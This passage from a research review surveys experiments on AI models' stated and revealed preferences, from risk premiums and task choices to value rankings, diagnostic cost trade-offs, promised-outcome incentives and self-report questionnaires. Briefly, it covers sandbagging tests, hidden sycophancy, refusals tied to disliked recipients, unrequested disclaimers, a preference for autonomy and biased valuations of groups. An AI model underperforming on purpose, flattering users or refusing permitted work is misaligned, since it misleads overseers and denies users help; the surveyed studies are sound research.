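The strictest standard requires a preference to have the same strength in every setting, such as always giving up 5% for certainty. GPT-5.6 comes close to meeting this standard in the token game, whoever the beneficiary is, but not when the sums grow. Most sensible people wouldn't meet it either.

By a weaker standard, preferences are stable if models keep the same rank relative to one another. Sonnet 5 was the most cautious of the six models at both $10 and $10 million, even though its premium more than doubled. Five of the six models that played the drone, triage and investment tasks also kept their order. The ranking changes more when the beneficiary changes. Across the nine models in the token game, the rank correlation between choices for themselves and choices for a person is only 0.31. Kimi was among the boldest with its own tokens and the most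 cautious with a person's. However, small differences determine this ranking, since five of the models tied at 9.50 when choosing for themselves.

The last possibility is that a model applies the same rule to different facts. *Alignment Revisited* (Gu, Wang and Han, 2025) suggests instead that a small change of context can lead a model to a different principle. The two explanations are easy to confuse, and as with a fitted utility, the best check on a proposed rule is whether it predicts new cases. GPT-5.6's caution at $10 and at $10 million fits that of a person with $6 million in savings. At $1 million, such a person would give up a premium of about 2% to avoid the risk. If the model gave up much more than that, the rule would be wrong.

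A rule should also give the same answer when only the wording changes. Mikaelson and colleagues built three scenarios in which a bad outcome has a stated consequence, such as a bridge closing or regulators seizing a bank. Rewording these scenarios moved the certainty equivalent by only 0.01 to 0.06 on the common scale, although the models were far from risk-neutral. In three other scenarios, a bad outcome meant only less of something, such as revenue or trips, and rewording moved the certainty equivalent by 0.15 to 0.24. The researchers think a stated consequence leaves the models with one defensible rule, and that when no consequence is stated, the models have to decide each time whether caution is called for.

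## What models say they prefer and what they choose

Those scenarios were hypothetical, so the models reported what they would choose without their answers having any consequences. Economists call this a stated preference. An observer infers a revealed preference from choices, and in the strict sense only from choices whose consequences the chooser then faces. Economists have long disagreed about which is better evidence of what people want, and AI researchers now have the same disagreement about models.

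### Why economists trust choices more than words

Suppose a shopper can afford either a basket of bread or a basket of fruit, and she buys the bread. In *Consumption Theory in Terms of Revealed Preference* (1948), Samuelson argued that an economist could work out her preferences from enough purchases at different prices and incomes, without asking her anything. The method can also detect inconsistency, because if she later buys the fruit when she could have afforded the bread, no fixed ranking of the two baskets explains both purchases.

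Asking people is less reliable because they tend to say they would pay more than they really do, an error known as hypothetical bias. A meta-analysis by John List and Craig Gallet (2001) found that people overstated what they would pay by an average factor of about three. A later one by James Murphy and colleagues (2005) covered 28 studies and found a median factor of only 1.35, with a few extreme cases far above it. Hypothetical stakes also affect how people respond to risk. Larger cash prizes made Holt and Laury's participants more cautious, but larger imaginary prizes hardly changed their choices.

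Experimenters therefore try to make their tasks incentive-compatible, meaning that people do best by answering truthfully. One way is to pay out a randomly chosen row of a price list, because any row might be the one that counts.

People can still make honest mistakes when real money is at stake, such as misreading a price list and choosing the wrong lottery. *How Are Preferences Revealed?* (2008), by John Beshears and colleagues, lists conditions in which choices are a poor guide to people's interests, including complicated options, little experience and passive choice. For example, an employee who stays on the default pension plan may like it, or may not have read the letter about it.

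*Should I State or Should I Show?* (2026) supports the case for choices with an experiment in which people conveyed their preferences to an AI agent more effectively through choices than through written instructions, mainly because they had trouble putting their preferences into words. Many didn't realise which method worked better for them. But the paper also notes that when someone's statements and choices differ, it may be unclear which reflects their true preference.

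### What could be at stake for a model

A consequence gives a chooser a reason to answer truthfully only if the chooser cares about it and expects it to happen. Experimenters can safely assume that people prefer more money to less, though they can make no equally safe assumption about a model. They could promise it an outcome it ranked highly in earlier questions, but in *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives* (2026), such promises did not improve the quality of models' work.

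Researchers can also make the model do what it chose. In *AI Revealed Preferences*, Wang, Lobanova and colleagues (2026) offered models two tasks and required them to start on the one they picked. They compare the design to incentive-compatible payment, with the work itself as the stake. The comparison is imperfect because it assumes that the model has a preference about which work it does, which is what the experiment is supposed to find out. But if a preference is a disposition to choose, the test doesn't require the model to mind which work it does. The choice determines what the model does next, so the researcher observes the behaviour directly instead of a prediction of it.

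Studies of stated and revealed preferences in models use three kinds of question:

- an abstract question, such as whether privacy matters more than truthfulness;
- a hypothetical dilemma, in which the model learns, for example, that it is monitoring a clinical trial and has to decide whether to report a lie;
- a performed choice, in which the model picks a task and then carries it out.

Many studies call the answers to hypothetical dilemmas revealed preferences. An economist would probably still call them stated preferences, just more detailed ones.

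### General principles and particular cases

Gu and colleagues wrote 23 abstract questions, each paired with several dilemmas, and put them to GPT-4.1, Gemini 2.0 Flash and Claude 3.7 Sonnet. They rephrased each abstract question ten times to estimate how often a model endorsed a principle, then measured how often it chose the option that fitted that principle in the dilemmas. The absolute difference between the two rates averaged 0.37 for GPT-4.1 and 0.36 for Gemini.

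Some of these deviations are not contradictions. GPT-4.1 agreed that sacrificing one life to save five is morally acceptable, and it steered a car into one pedestrian to save five people. When swerving would have killed two pedestrians, the model did not swerve. Gu and colleagues treat this as a switch from judging by outcomes to following a rule against harming people. But accepting one death to save five people doesn't commit anyone to accepting two deaths to save five. If these were the only two dilemmas, the model would score a deviation of 0.5 for a defensible pair of answers. The average deviation therefore depends heavily on how many of the dilemmas were designed to change the answer.

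Another case looks more like a double standard. GPT-4.1 agreed that employees should be paid according to their contribution. When a colleague who had contributed 5% less than others asked for equal bonuses, the model attributed the request to self-interest. It chose the other explanation, that performance is hard to measure, when the prompt cast it as that employee. Still, the question was about the motive for the request, not how to divide the bonuses.

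The models' explanations were no more reliable than their principles. GPT-4.1 preferred a very attractive partner to a better-paid one when it played a man called Peter, but preferred the better-paid one when it played a woman called Kate. The prompts were otherwise the same, yet it justified Kate's choice by compatibility and never mentioned gender.

Gu and colleagues also report a second measure, the Kullback–Leibler divergence. If a model endorses a principle with probability q in the abstract and follows it with probability p in the dilemmas, the divergence is

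p ln(p/q) + (1−p) ln((1−p)/(1−q)).

GPT-4.1 averaged 0.70 and Gemini 0.42, and the paper concludes that context changes GPT-4.1's internal reasoning more deeply. The formula can't show that, because it uses the same answers as the simple difference. It gives more weight to shifts that start near unanimity, so a fall from 90% to 60% scores 0.31, while a fall from 65% to 35% scores only 0.19. GPT-4.1 may have scored higher only because its abstract answers were more one-sided.

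Wang and colleagues object that the study didn't measure revealed preferences, because no model had reason to think it was really steering a car, and so none faced consequences in either condition. Strictly speaking, they are right, but the results are still useful to someone who has read a model's principles and wants to know how it would apply them to a case. The study measured the gap between a model's answers about principles and its answers about cases, and the gap between its answers and its actions could be larger or smaller.

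Claude 3.7 Sonnet does not appear in the comparison because it gave neutral answers to 84% of the abstract questions, even though the prompts asked for one of two options. It did choose in the dilemmas. Gu and colleagues suspect that it learned in training to avoid committing to principles that could attract criticism. Declining to rank two principles without knowing the case may also be reasonable.

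### When a model may answer "it depends"

*Mind the Gap* (Mahajan, Kendiukhov and colleagues, 2026) tested how much that decision matters by comparing 24 models' stated and revealed rankings of 16 values. The values, which include truthfulness, privacy, justice and creativity, come from an earlier study by Chiu and colleagues, who drew them from principles published by Anthropic and OpenAI.

For the stated ranking, a model compared the values two at a time, in both orders and in five wordings. Each value was ranked by its share of wins. For the revealed ranking, the model chose between two actions in 3,000 dilemmas, also from Chiu and colleagues. A language model had already labelled each action with the values that supported it. Each choice counted as a win for the values behind the chosen action and a loss for those behind the rejected one. The Elo system, which is used to rank chess players,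 then turned these wins and losses into a ranking, giving more credit for beating a highly rated value.

Spearman's rank correlation compares the two rankings. If d is the difference between a value's two ranks, then

ρ = 1 − 6Σd² / (n(n² − 1)),

where n is 16. The forced-choice version of each test offered only two options, while the expanded version also let the model answer that the two were equal or that it depends. The last column of the table shows how closely the correlation followed the models' general capability, across the 16 models with a score on the Epoch Capabilities Index.

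| Stated answers | Choices in dilemmas | Correlation between the rankings | Link with capability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Forced | Forced | varied widely; about 0.2 for Llama 3.1 405B | −0.20 |
| Expanded | Forced | higher; about 0.7 for Llama 3.1 405B | 0.58 |
| Expanded | Expanded | near zero or negative for many models | −0.04 |

For Llama 3.1 405B, the rise in correlation from 0.2 to 0.7 is large. At 0.2, a value's two ranks typically differ by almost six places out of 16, when random rankings would differ by about six and a half. At 0.7, they differ by about three and a half. With only 16 values, a correlation must reach about 0.5 to pass the usual significance test, so 0.7 passes, while 0.2 is compatible with no relationship between the rankings.

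Both rankings leave out neutral answers, which affects the two expanded conditions differently. If a model has no clear preference between privacy and justice but has to rank them, its answer may depend on the order of the options or the wording. Such answers add noise to the stated ranking and pull the correlation towards zero. Letting the model answer "it depends", and then excluding those answers, removes much of the noise.

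Even the most decisive model gave neutral answers to 48.2% of the abstract comparisons, and some models gave neutral answers to nearly all of them. The correlation of 0.7 therefore shows that the model's dilemma choices agree with a ranking based on, at most, about half of the comparisons.

Dropping neutral answers can also reorder the values. Suppose each value appears in 100 comparisons. Truthfulness wins 55 and loses 45, for a score of 55%. Creativity wins 6 and loses 4, and the model answers "it depends" in the other 90. Without the neutral answers, creativity scores 60% and ranks above truthfulness, although the model chose it only six times. If each neutral answer counted as half a win, creativity would score 51% and rank below truthfulness. A share of wins also doesn't reflect how popular the opposing values are, so a value that won a few comparisons against unpopular values would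 rank as highly as one that won just as often against popular ones.

When the dilemmas also allowed neutral answers, some models usually didn't choose. Gemma 3 4B answered that the two actions were equal about 70% of the time, and versions of Mistral 3 8B were neutral in nearly every dilemma. If a model is neutral in 97% of 3,000 dilemmas, only 90 choices remain to rank 16 values. The ranking is then mostly noise. Its correlation with any other ranking will be close to zero on average, but can fall anywhere between about −0.5 and 0.5 by chance, so the negative correlations don't show that a model acts against its stated values.

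The Llama models kept making definite choices in most dilemmas. If the lack of choices explains the collapse, their correlations should fall less than the Mistral models' did. Mahajan and colleagues also excluded models that were neutral more than 99% of the time. They say they left out neutral answers because ties would make a strict ranking impossible, but they conclude that future studies should model neutrality explicitly.

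Part of the rise from 0.2 to 0.7 could come from a change in wording. The original study asked which value was "more important to uphold", while the expanded version asked which should take priority when the two conflict. It is unclear from the paper whether the forced-choice baseline kept the original wording. If it did, the newer questions may have matched the dilemmas better simply because both are about conflicts.

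A neutral answer also means something different in response to a general question than in response to a dilemma. Whether privacy should yield to truthfulness depends on the case. A dilemma supplies the case, so "it depends" is harder to defend there, although the description may still omit something important. In the experiment, a model can decline to choose without consequences, but an AI that is really monitoring a clinical trial can't, because leaving the lie unreported is one of the two actions.

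Mahajan and colleagues also tried to close the gap by putting each model's stated ranking into its system prompt. The prompt told the model to find the highest-ranked value behind each action and choose accordingly. Only a few small models improved, and the Claude models consistently got worse. The models may have failed to follow the ranking, or they may have followed it but disagreed with the labels about which values each action served. The correlation can't distinguish between these explanations.

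### Choosing a task and then doing it

Wang and colleagues ran three experiments on 20 models from ten providers. In each, the model wrote "A" or "B" on the first line before starting work. The researchers randomised the order of the options and corrected the preference scores for position.

One experiment offered two lengths of the same task, with one list always twice as long as the other. Three kinds of task were tedious: converting temperatures, writing numbers as Roman numerals and sorting words alphabetically. The other three were creative: writing crossword clues, metaphors and joke expansions of acronyms. Since a metaphor takes more text than a Roman numeral, the researchers compared tasks by the number of tokens they required. For each model and task they fitted

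P(shorter) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(a + b log₂T))),

where T is the average number of tokens in the shorter version. They then averaged this probability over the model's usual range of lengths. If a model picks the shorter list 80% of the time for tedious work and 50% for creative work, the gap is 0.3.

Most models leaned more towards the short version when the work was tedious. The gap was larger in more capable models, though its correlation with capability was 0.83 among the nine that always reason before answering and only 0.58, which could be chance, among the nine that don't. Wang and colleagues call this tedium aversion and point out that saving tokens can't explain it, because the models didn't avoid long creative tasks to the same extent.

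Avoiding errors might explain it, though. Each tedious task has correct answers, and the models were told not to show their working, so every extra item was another chance to make a mistake. A joke can't be wrong in the same way. Testing the models on a long, tedious task that is almost impossible to get wrong, such as copying out a list, would help to separate the two explanations.

In another experiment, the models chose which of two questions to answer. The researchers took 180 questions from Quora, 20 in each of nine categories, and added 20 "leisure" questions. To make these, they let models write about anything they liked, then had a language model invent a question that each text could answer. Nearly every model ranked the leisure questions highest, followed by requests to explain a concept or solve a technical problem. All 20 models disfavoured requests for recommendations and for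 ethical judgements. The gap between the top and bottom categories was usually more than 600 Elo points. At a gap of 600, a model chooses the higher-ranked option about 97% of the time.

Two quite different methods agree on the leisure result. What a model writes when it can choose any topic predicts which questions it picks from a pair. The model may treat these questions as a break from work, but it may also pick them because they are the easiest to answer, since they call for the kind of text that models produce most readily.

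The models also avoided questions whose honest answers would be unwelcome. Given a choice between one of these and a similar question without that risk, they chose the uncomfortable one only about 14% of the time. Wang and colleagues interpret this as a hidden form of sycophancy, the habit of telling users what they want to hear. However, the models themselves labelled which questions had uncomfortable answers, and their labels agreed only moderately.

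To test preferences about more realistic work, the researchers used 180 tasks from GDPval, OpenAI's collection of professional assignments. The models tended to prefer scientific and technical work and to avoid real estate, retail and finance. They agreed less about these tasks than about the questions, with a median rank correlation between two models of 0.53 for the nine sectors, compared with 0.79 for the ten question categories. Such agreement makes it less likely that the choices are random, but it also means that the models differ little in which types of question they prefer.

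The GDPval experiment also departs from the strict idea of a revealed preference. To save money, Wang and colleagues cut off each answer after 300 tokens, so no model finished its assignment. They argue that this doesn't matter because the model had no way to detect the limit when it chose. They are right about incentives, which depend on what the chooser expects. But the prompt referred to files that the model would receive later, and a model that recognised an experiment might have doubted that it would have to do the whole job.

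Models still chose partly by position when they had to do the work, so stakes of this kind did not make them attend only to the content of the options. On the GDPval tasks, Llama 3.3 70B would choose the first of two equally attractive tasks 257 times as often as the second. Claude Sonnet 4.6 leaned towards the second option with questions and towards the first with professional tasks. This bias was weaker in the models that reason before answering.

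Position also affects the evidence for the claim that preferences become more coherent with capability. When models chose between questions, the choices of more capable models formed fewer cycles. The correlation was −0.67, or −0.60 without the models that strongly favored one position. For the professional tasks, the correlation without those models was only −0.25, which is well within the range of chance.

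The experiments have no condition in which a model chooses between the same tasks without having to do either. Adding one would be easy and would directly measure hypothetical bias in models. If models made the same choices in both conditions, researchers could rely on hypothetical questions about tasks with more confidence.

Anthropic reports similar tests of its own models in system cards, which describe a model's safety testing and behaviour. According to the summary *Task Preferences*, the company compared 3,600 synthetic tasks in pairs for the April 2026 card on Claude Mythos Preview. The best predictors of the models' choices were a task's helpfulness, harmlessness and difficulty. Mythos Preview favoured difficult tasks more than any other model tested, and it was the first with a statistically significant preference for tasks that allowed it more autonomy. The preference for difficult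 tasks is compatible with tedium aversion, since a long list of temperatures is tedious but not difficult. The newest card, for Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2, appeared in November 2026. The blogger Mowshowitz (2026) writes in *Fable and Mythos 5.2* that its welfare assessment "contained few surprises".

Wang and colleagues point out that these cards cover only Claude models and a handful of task properties. Their study covers more models and properties, but it examines only preferences about which work to do. It provides little evidence about how a model would trade off other people's interests.

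### Costs inferred from games and diagnoses

Trade-offs are easier to infer when a choice affects several things at once. *Jointly Modeling Preferences and Imperfect Decision-Making in Large Language Models* (2026) compared the weights three models gave to different outcomes when asked directly with the weights implied by their moves in games. All three gave the environment a high weight when asked, but their moves in a game about sharing a common resource implied a weight close to zero. According to the paper, different preferences can lead to the same move, so a game may fail to detect a preference the model has.

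Medical diagnosis allows a more precise test, because how certain a doctor should be before acting depends on how serious each possible mistake is. *Can Revealed Preferences Clarify LLM Alignment and Steering?* (Yamin, Tang and colleagues, 2026) compared the seriousness that models' decisions implied for each mistake with the seriousness the models reported. The cases described patients who might have structural heart disease, diabetes or a fever, and crying infants who might have colic. A model estimated the probability of the condition in one session and decided in another whether to diagnose it, rule it out or defer.

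Suppose a false alarm costs 1, a missed case costs 4 and deferring costs 0.5. If the probability of disease is p, the expected costs are

- 1 − p for diagnosing it;
- 4p for ruling it out;
- 0.5 for deferring.

The best policy is to rule the disease out below 12.5%, diagnose it above 50% and defer in between. A researcher can also infer the penalties from a model's decisions, much as with the switching row of a price list. If the decisions change at 12.5% and 50%, the model is treating a missed case as four times as bad as a false alarm. Real decisions don't switch at exact thresholds, so Yamin and colleagues used a random utility model to find the penalties that best explained them.

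To test a set of costs, they used it with the model's own probability estimate to calculate the best decision for each patient, then counted how often the model had made that decision. The table shows the results for costs the model reported in general, costs it reported for the particular patient, and costs inferred from its decisions. The last column also uses inferred costs, but for decisions the model made after the prompt told it the probability it had estimated in another session.

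| Model | Reported in general | Reported for the patient | Inferred | Inferred, estimate in prompt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5, minimal reasoning | 24.2% | 28.0% | 82.2% | 86.9% |
| GPT-5, high reasoning | 58.0% | 57.9% | 74.6% | 100.0% |
| Llama 4 Scout | 54.8% | 60.4% | 61.3% | 85.0% |
| DeepSeek R1 | 41.2% | 32.4% | 73.1% | 94.5% |

The models' decisions poorly matched how bad they said each kind of error was. GPT-5 with minimal reasoning chose the action implied by its own answers less than a third of the time, which is worse than choosing at random among the three actions. The models tended to say that a missed case was worse, relative to a false alarm, than their decisions implied.

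The comparison favours the inferred costs, because the researchers fitted them to the same decisions they used as the test. With so few costs to adjust, this advantage is probably small for a model that weighs each case. But a high score doesn't prove that a model weighs anything. Some models deferred almost every time in some conditions, and a very low cost of deferring fits that behaviour almost perfectly.

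The models may also have answered a different question from the one that interested the researchers. The prompt asked what the costs "should be" in a system for supporting doctors, not which costs the model applied in its own decisions. A doctor might sincerely recommend one standard and follow another without being wrong about either. The question about costs also described deferral as sending the patient for further tests, while the decision prompt asked only whether the model could make a decision. A model that answered "no" may have been reporting uncertainty rather than choosing tests over a diagnosis.

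Adding the model's own probability estimate to the prompt made the model more decisive and raised its implied cost of deferring. If the estimate gives the model no new information, the change is an elicitation artifact, because the patient and the evidence are the same. However, the prompt's phrase "has been estimated" left the source unclear, so the model could have taken the figure as a second opinion. Labeling the estimate as the model's own would remove this ambiguity.

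Yamin and colleagues then told the models which costs to use. The implied costs usually moved in the right direction, but often too little or too far. GPT-5 with high reasoning came closest to the target most often, but its implied costs still moved the wrong way in 12.5% of cases, compared with 25% for GPT-5 with minimal reasoning. DeepSeek R1's moved the wrong way most often. A hospital that tells a model to treat a missed case as four times as bad as a false alarm would therefore have to check the model's decisions, because neither the instruction nor the model's stated priorities reliably predict them.

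## Whether measured preferences predict behaviour in other tasks

Researchers usually test a fitted utility only on how well it predicts choices between held-out pairs of outcomes. Those pairs come from the same list of outcomes as the pairs used for fitting, with the same wording and the same one-letter answer format. Predicting behaviour in a different task is harder, because the language model has to connect the task with the outcome it prefers, and that connection has to affect what it writes or does despite everything else the prompt asks for. A coherent preference can therefore fail to predict behaviour in other tasks.

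### Promised outcomes as incentives

In *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives*, Yujun Zhou and Christopher Ackerman promised seven models an outcome in return for good writing. *Do LLMs Have Desires?*, a forum post about the experiments, reports that the models rated people from sub-Saharan African countries as much more valuable than people from Western Europe, and atheists and Muslims as much more valuable than Christians. It gives these rankings as the motive for the experiments, because they would be far more worrying if models acted on them.

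The researchers first fitted a utility to each model's choices in four domains: religions, animal species, countries and political policies. Outside the policy domain, each outcome was a number of lives saved, such as 60 giant pandas. The utilities predicted 94.4% of held-out choices on average. In the religion domain, though, every model's three favourite outcomes each saved 1,000 people and its three least favourite each saved one, so the number alone probably determines many of the choices.

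Each model then wrote essays, grant proposal abstracts, technical incident reports and translations from Chinese. The prompt described a competition and said that a sponsor would fund a particular outcome if the text won. Two versions of the prompt were identical except that one promised an outcome from the top third of the model's own ranking and the other promised one from the bottom third. A panel of three language models compared the two texts without seeing these promises. The panel called more than half of the 8,400 pairs ties, and the win rates exclude them.

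Zhou and Ackerman used the same procedure to test three other changes to the prompt.

| Version of the prompt | Compared with | Win rate | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Highly ranked outcome | Low-ranked outcome | 51.2% | 48.7–53.6% |
| Instruction to try hard | No such instruction | 76.8% | 71.8–81.8% |
| "You are a world-class" writer | "You are a skilled" writer | 61.2% | 57.1–65.7% |
| Harmful outcome | No outcome | 40.5% | 35.7–45.3% |

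The better prize did not reliably improve the writing in any of the 28 combinations of model and task, while the instruction to try hard reliably improved it in 25. The models could therefore write better than they normally did, and the judges could detect the improvement. Length may explain part of it, since the instruction made incident reports 66 words longer on average and the judges tended to prefer longer texts. But the instruction also improved features such as the depth of an essay's argument, after allowing for length.

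Larger differences in utility didn't produce reliably higher win rates, as they might have if only very attractive prizes had an effect. The models wrote no better when the prize was saving 1,000 people than when no prize was stated. Letting them reason before writing their essays made no difference either. The interval in the table is consistent with a small effect, but one much weaker than the effect of telling the model to try.

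### What the missing incentive means

The models clearly had preferences, because they chose some outcomes over others very consistently. Working harder for a preferred outcome is a separate disposition, and people don't always have it either. Someone can sincerely want a stranger's surgery to succeed without doing her own job any better on the day of the operation.

In her case, effort would change nothing. In the experiment it was supposed to, but only if the model believed the promise. Suppose the model gives the promise a probability q of being true, extra effort raises its chance of winning by d, and it values the outcome v more than no outcome. The expected benefit of the effort is then

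q × d × v.

If q is close to zero, so is the product, even when v is large. A model that has seen many invented scenarios has good reason to doubt that a sponsor will save 1,000 people because of an essay. But when it chooses between two outcomes in a questionnaire, it can take both as given.

The harmful outcomes made the writing worse, so the models didn't ignore the sentence about the sponsor, which is some evidence against complete disbelief. However, Zhou and Ackerman picked causes that post-training had probably taught the models to avoid, and reading about such a cause could make a model less cooperative even if it doesn't believe that anyone will fund it. To help separate disbelief from indifference, researchers could ask each model how likely it thinks the funding is and check whether the prize has more effect when the answer is higher.

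The researchers conclude that seemingly misaligned preferences are not necessarily a safety concern. That conclusion is reasonable for the risk they tested, which is that a model might work harder for causes it favours. But a bias about nationalities could do harm without affecting essay quality, for example if someone asks the model where to send aid.

### Advice, refusals and performance

Slama, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *When Do LLM Preferences Predict Downstream Behavior?*, tested advice of this kind at the UK AI Security Institute. They asked five leading models, which they don't name, to choose between pairs drawn from 72 possible donation recipients, and to rank half of the recipients directly. The ranking implied by the choices correlated with the direct ranking at 0.91 to 0.92, depending on the model.

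In separate sessions, the models advised a user which of two recipients to give to. Their advice correlated with their measured preferences at 0.94 to 0.98. When the models divided $100,000 among 36 recipients, the correlations were 0.80 to 0.91. None of the prompts told them to act on their preferences.

The first result is less surprising than it looks, because "Which do you prefer?" and "Which should I donate to?" are similar questions about the same pairs. The answers to them agreed even more closely than the two measures of preference did, so the donation question works almost like another way of measuring preferences. A model may also say it prefers an organisation and recommend it for the same reason, such as a belief that the organisation does good work. Telling the models that the decision was subjective may also have encouraged them to use their own preferences. The result still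 matters because users do ask such questions, and the advice they receive would reflect a ranking they don't know about.

Refusals are better evidence of transfer because refusing is a different behaviour from ranking. All five models refused more often when the choice involved recipients they liked less, with correlations of 0.57 to 0.83. When three of the models refused to advise on their favourite quarter of recipients, they said in 96% to 99% of cases that the decision was personal, compared with 51% to 61% for their least favourite quarter. However, a model might both rank an organisation low and avoid discussing it because the organisation is controversial, so the low ranking may not cause the refusal.

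The models' accuracy hardly varied with their preferences. Slama and colleagues gave the models yes-or-no questions about short passages and said that correct answers would help a user win money for a particular recipient. Two models were slightly more accurate for recipients they preferred. In one of these two, accuracy rose from 88.9% for the least preferred recipients to 89.5% for the most preferred, or about 64 more correct answers out of 9,427. Another model tended to be more accurate for recipients it preferred less, and the remaining two showed no reliable difference.

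The researchers also gave the models longer tasks that involved using tools, including cybersecurity challenges, and found no significant effect, but these tests could easily have missed one. In the larger set, each model attempted each of 53 tasks 25 times for recipients it liked and 25 times for recipients it disliked. With success rates near 50%, chance alone could produce a difference of two or three percentage points, several times the effect on the reading questions.

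Slama and colleagues were interested in sandbagging, or deliberately performing below one's ability, but did not measure it directly. They suggest that training for helpfulness may override a model's preferences when the model is working for a user. Alternatively, the preferences may be shallow associations, enough to rank organisations but not to guide a longer piece of work. Both explanations also fit the writing experiment. In both studies, preferences had little or no effect on how well the models worked, and the clearest effects came when the models had to judge the same options in a new task.

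### From elicitation tasks to games

Games can test whether preferences transfer from one choice of action to another. In *Jointly Modeling Preferences and Imperfect Decision-Making in Large Language Models*, Abels, Fernández Domingos and Lenaerts tested three models on fifteen elicitation tasks and three games with a scripted partner. In the public goods game, contributing tokens costs the player money but gives the partner a larger benefit. In another game, the players contribute to avoid a collective loss, and in the third they draw on a shared resource that can run out.

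The researchers assumed that a model values its own payoff X, its partner's payoff Y and an environmental outcome E by the formula

U = [m((1 − s)X + sY) − g|X − Y| + eE] / 10.

Here m, g and e are the weights on money, inequality and the environment, and s is the share of the weight on money that goes to the partner. In a final round, where the player chooses k from 0 to 10 tokens, the probability of each choice is

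P(k) = (1 − ε) × exp(βU(k)) / Σ exp(βU(j)) + ε/11.

The sum runs over all eleven choices. β measures how reliably the model picks options with higher utility, and ε is the share of choices it makes at random. Fitting β and ε together with the preferences keeps mistakes from being counted as preferences. For example, a completely selfish player who chooses at random 10% of the time contributes half a token on average, and a fit that doesn't account for errors could show that player as slightly generous.

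In the elicitation tasks, all three models gave about equal weight to their own payoff and their partner's, so s was about 0.5. In the games, s was close to zero. Suppose each contributed token returns 0.6 tokens to the player and 0.8 to the partner, so the player loses 0.4 and the partner gains 0.8. Ignoring inequality and the environment, a player with an s of 0.5 values each contributed token at −0.2 + 0.4 = 0.2 tokens and should contribute everything, while a player with an s of 0 values it at −0.4 and should contribute nothing.

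Abels and colleagues used the preferences and error rates from the elicitation tasks to predict choices in the final round of each game. In every game, all three models earned more for themselves than predicted. The difference was largest for Muse Glimmer 30B and Qwen 3.8 27B in the public goods game, where their elicitation answers implied a fairly even division, but they took high payoffs and left their partners with low ones. Because the comparison uses payoffs, it doesn't give a success rate to compare with the 94.4% from the writing study. Environmental outcomes were often worse than predicted, though this pattern was less consistent.

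Poor planning can't explain these errors, because there are no rounds to plan for after the last one. A question about how to divide money may suggest that the issue is fairness, while a game may suggest that the aim is to earn tokens. If so, the two settings produce different preferences, and the difference between them isn't just measurement noise.

Predictions from one game to another worked better. The researchers had each model play as 23 characters with different priorities, such as caring only about the environment. They then used the preferences and errors from one game, without adjustment, to predict behaviour in another. These predictions were usually at least as accurate as those that assumed the model followed its instructions perfectly.

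This shows that behaviour in one game can help predict behaviour in another, but it is weaker evidence about the models' own preferences. Both games' prompts included the character description, which could have produced the agreement by itself. For the character who cared only about the environment, the estimated weight on the environment still varied by game, averaging 0.98 in the collective-loss game and 0.42 in the shared-resource game. Without characters, s was close to zero in all three games. This is better evidence of a preference that persists across games, although it comes from only three models.

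### A questionnaire written for language models

Questionnaires cost less than games, and for people's attitudes to risk they predicted real behaviour better than paid tasks did. But most questionnaires for models use human personality traits, which might miss the ways models differ. For *An LLM-Native Psychometric Instrument Reveals a Self-Report–Behavior Gap Across 25 Models*, Contreras (2026) wrote 300 items about habits such as refusing harmless requests and adding unrequested disclaimers. Each of the 25 models answered every item 30 times.

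The answers fell into five reliable factors: responsiveness, deference, guardedness, boldness and verbosity. To test whether these predicted behaviour, Contreras collected 2,500 answers to ordinary user requests. Three language models rated all of them, and 151 people rated a sample. The average correlation between the tested models' self-descriptions and the human ratings was 0.09, with an interval from −0.07 to 0.18.

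Unreliable ratings explain little of the mismatch between models' self-descriptions and how people rated them. The people and the judging models agreed reasonably well, with an average correlation of 0.51. People's ratings were most reliable for guardedness, yet their correlation with the models' self-descriptions was −0.14. Claude Opus 4.6, for example, described itself as far less guarded than the average model, but people rated it slightly more guarded than average. Verbosity had the highest correlation, at 0.40, but with only 25 models even that could be chance. Models that described themselves as verbose wrote barely more words than the others.

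Besides statements to rate, the questionnaire had short scenarios with four possible responses, meant to cover the same habits. The two formats ranked the models in unrelated orders, with an average correlation of −0.07. The factors are highly reliable within one format but not consistent across the two, as would be expected of an elicitation artifact.

Contreras also found that the models' descriptions of their own responsiveness correlated at 0.53 with the judging models' ratings but only 0.18 with people's. Language models may share an idea of what a responsive assistant sounds like. Zhou and Ackerman used only language models as judges, so repeating part of their experiment with human readers would be a useful check.

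A small difference between a model's self-description and its decisions can be weak evidence that one predicts the other. Yang, Miao and colleagues (2026) built eleven decision tasks for *ActTraitBench* and kept only those in which people's decisions correlated with their self-descriptions. For each of five personality traits, they squared the difference between a model's self-description and its decisions, both on a scale from 1 to 5, and took the average. People scored 0.445, which corresponds to a typical difference of about two thirds of a point. The largest Qwen3 model scored 1.541, or about one and a quarter points, and the smallest scored 0.189. But the smallest model's self-descriptions and decisions were both near the middle of the scale, so its low score is little evidence about its personality. A large difference can also be misleading, because self-descriptions that are always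 one point too high would still rank the models correctly.

### Matching the question to the behaviour

General personality questions predict specific acts poorly even in people, with correlations that rarely exceed 0.20. Questions about what someone intends to do in a particular situation predict behaviour much better, with a correlation of about 0.47. In *Rethinking Psychometric Evaluation of LLMs*, Kocielnik, Han and colleagues (2026) tested whether the same is true of models. They used general items such as "I see myself as someone who is cautious" and specific ones such as whether the model intended to turn over cards carefully in the card game it was about to play.

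Eleven models answered both kinds of question and did four tasks. One was the card game, and the others tested sycophancy, honesty about confidence, and implicit bias (stereotyped associations between groups and words). The researchers varied the temperature, the system prompt and other settings, and measured whether each model's answers and behaviour changed together. The table gives the average correlations for the specific questions. The last column compares a model's behaviour with and without the questionnaire in the same conversation.

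| Task | Answers and behaviour, same conversation | Answers and behaviour, separate conversations | Behaviour with and without the questionnaire |
|---|---|---|---|
| Honesty | 0.67 | 0.53 | 0.45 |
| Sycophancy | 0.47 | −0.07 | −0.02 |
| Card game | 0.22 | 0.12 | 0.41 |
| Implicit bias | −0.59 | −0.66 | 0.98 |

Specific questions clearly predicted behaviour better than general traits did. For honesty, sycophancy and the card game, even the best general trait had a correlation of only 0.06 to 0.07 with behaviour in the same conversation.

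Putting the questions and the task in one conversation also raised the correlations, but it changed the models' behaviour. The questions described a policy, such as avoiding losses or seeking gains, and models tended to adopt it. For sycophancy, this seems to explain the whole correlation. When the questionnaire was in a separate conversation, the model's behaviour was unrelated to its behaviour when the two were together. A high correlation within a single conversation is therefore a poor guide to how a model will act for a user whose conversation doesn't include the questionnaire.

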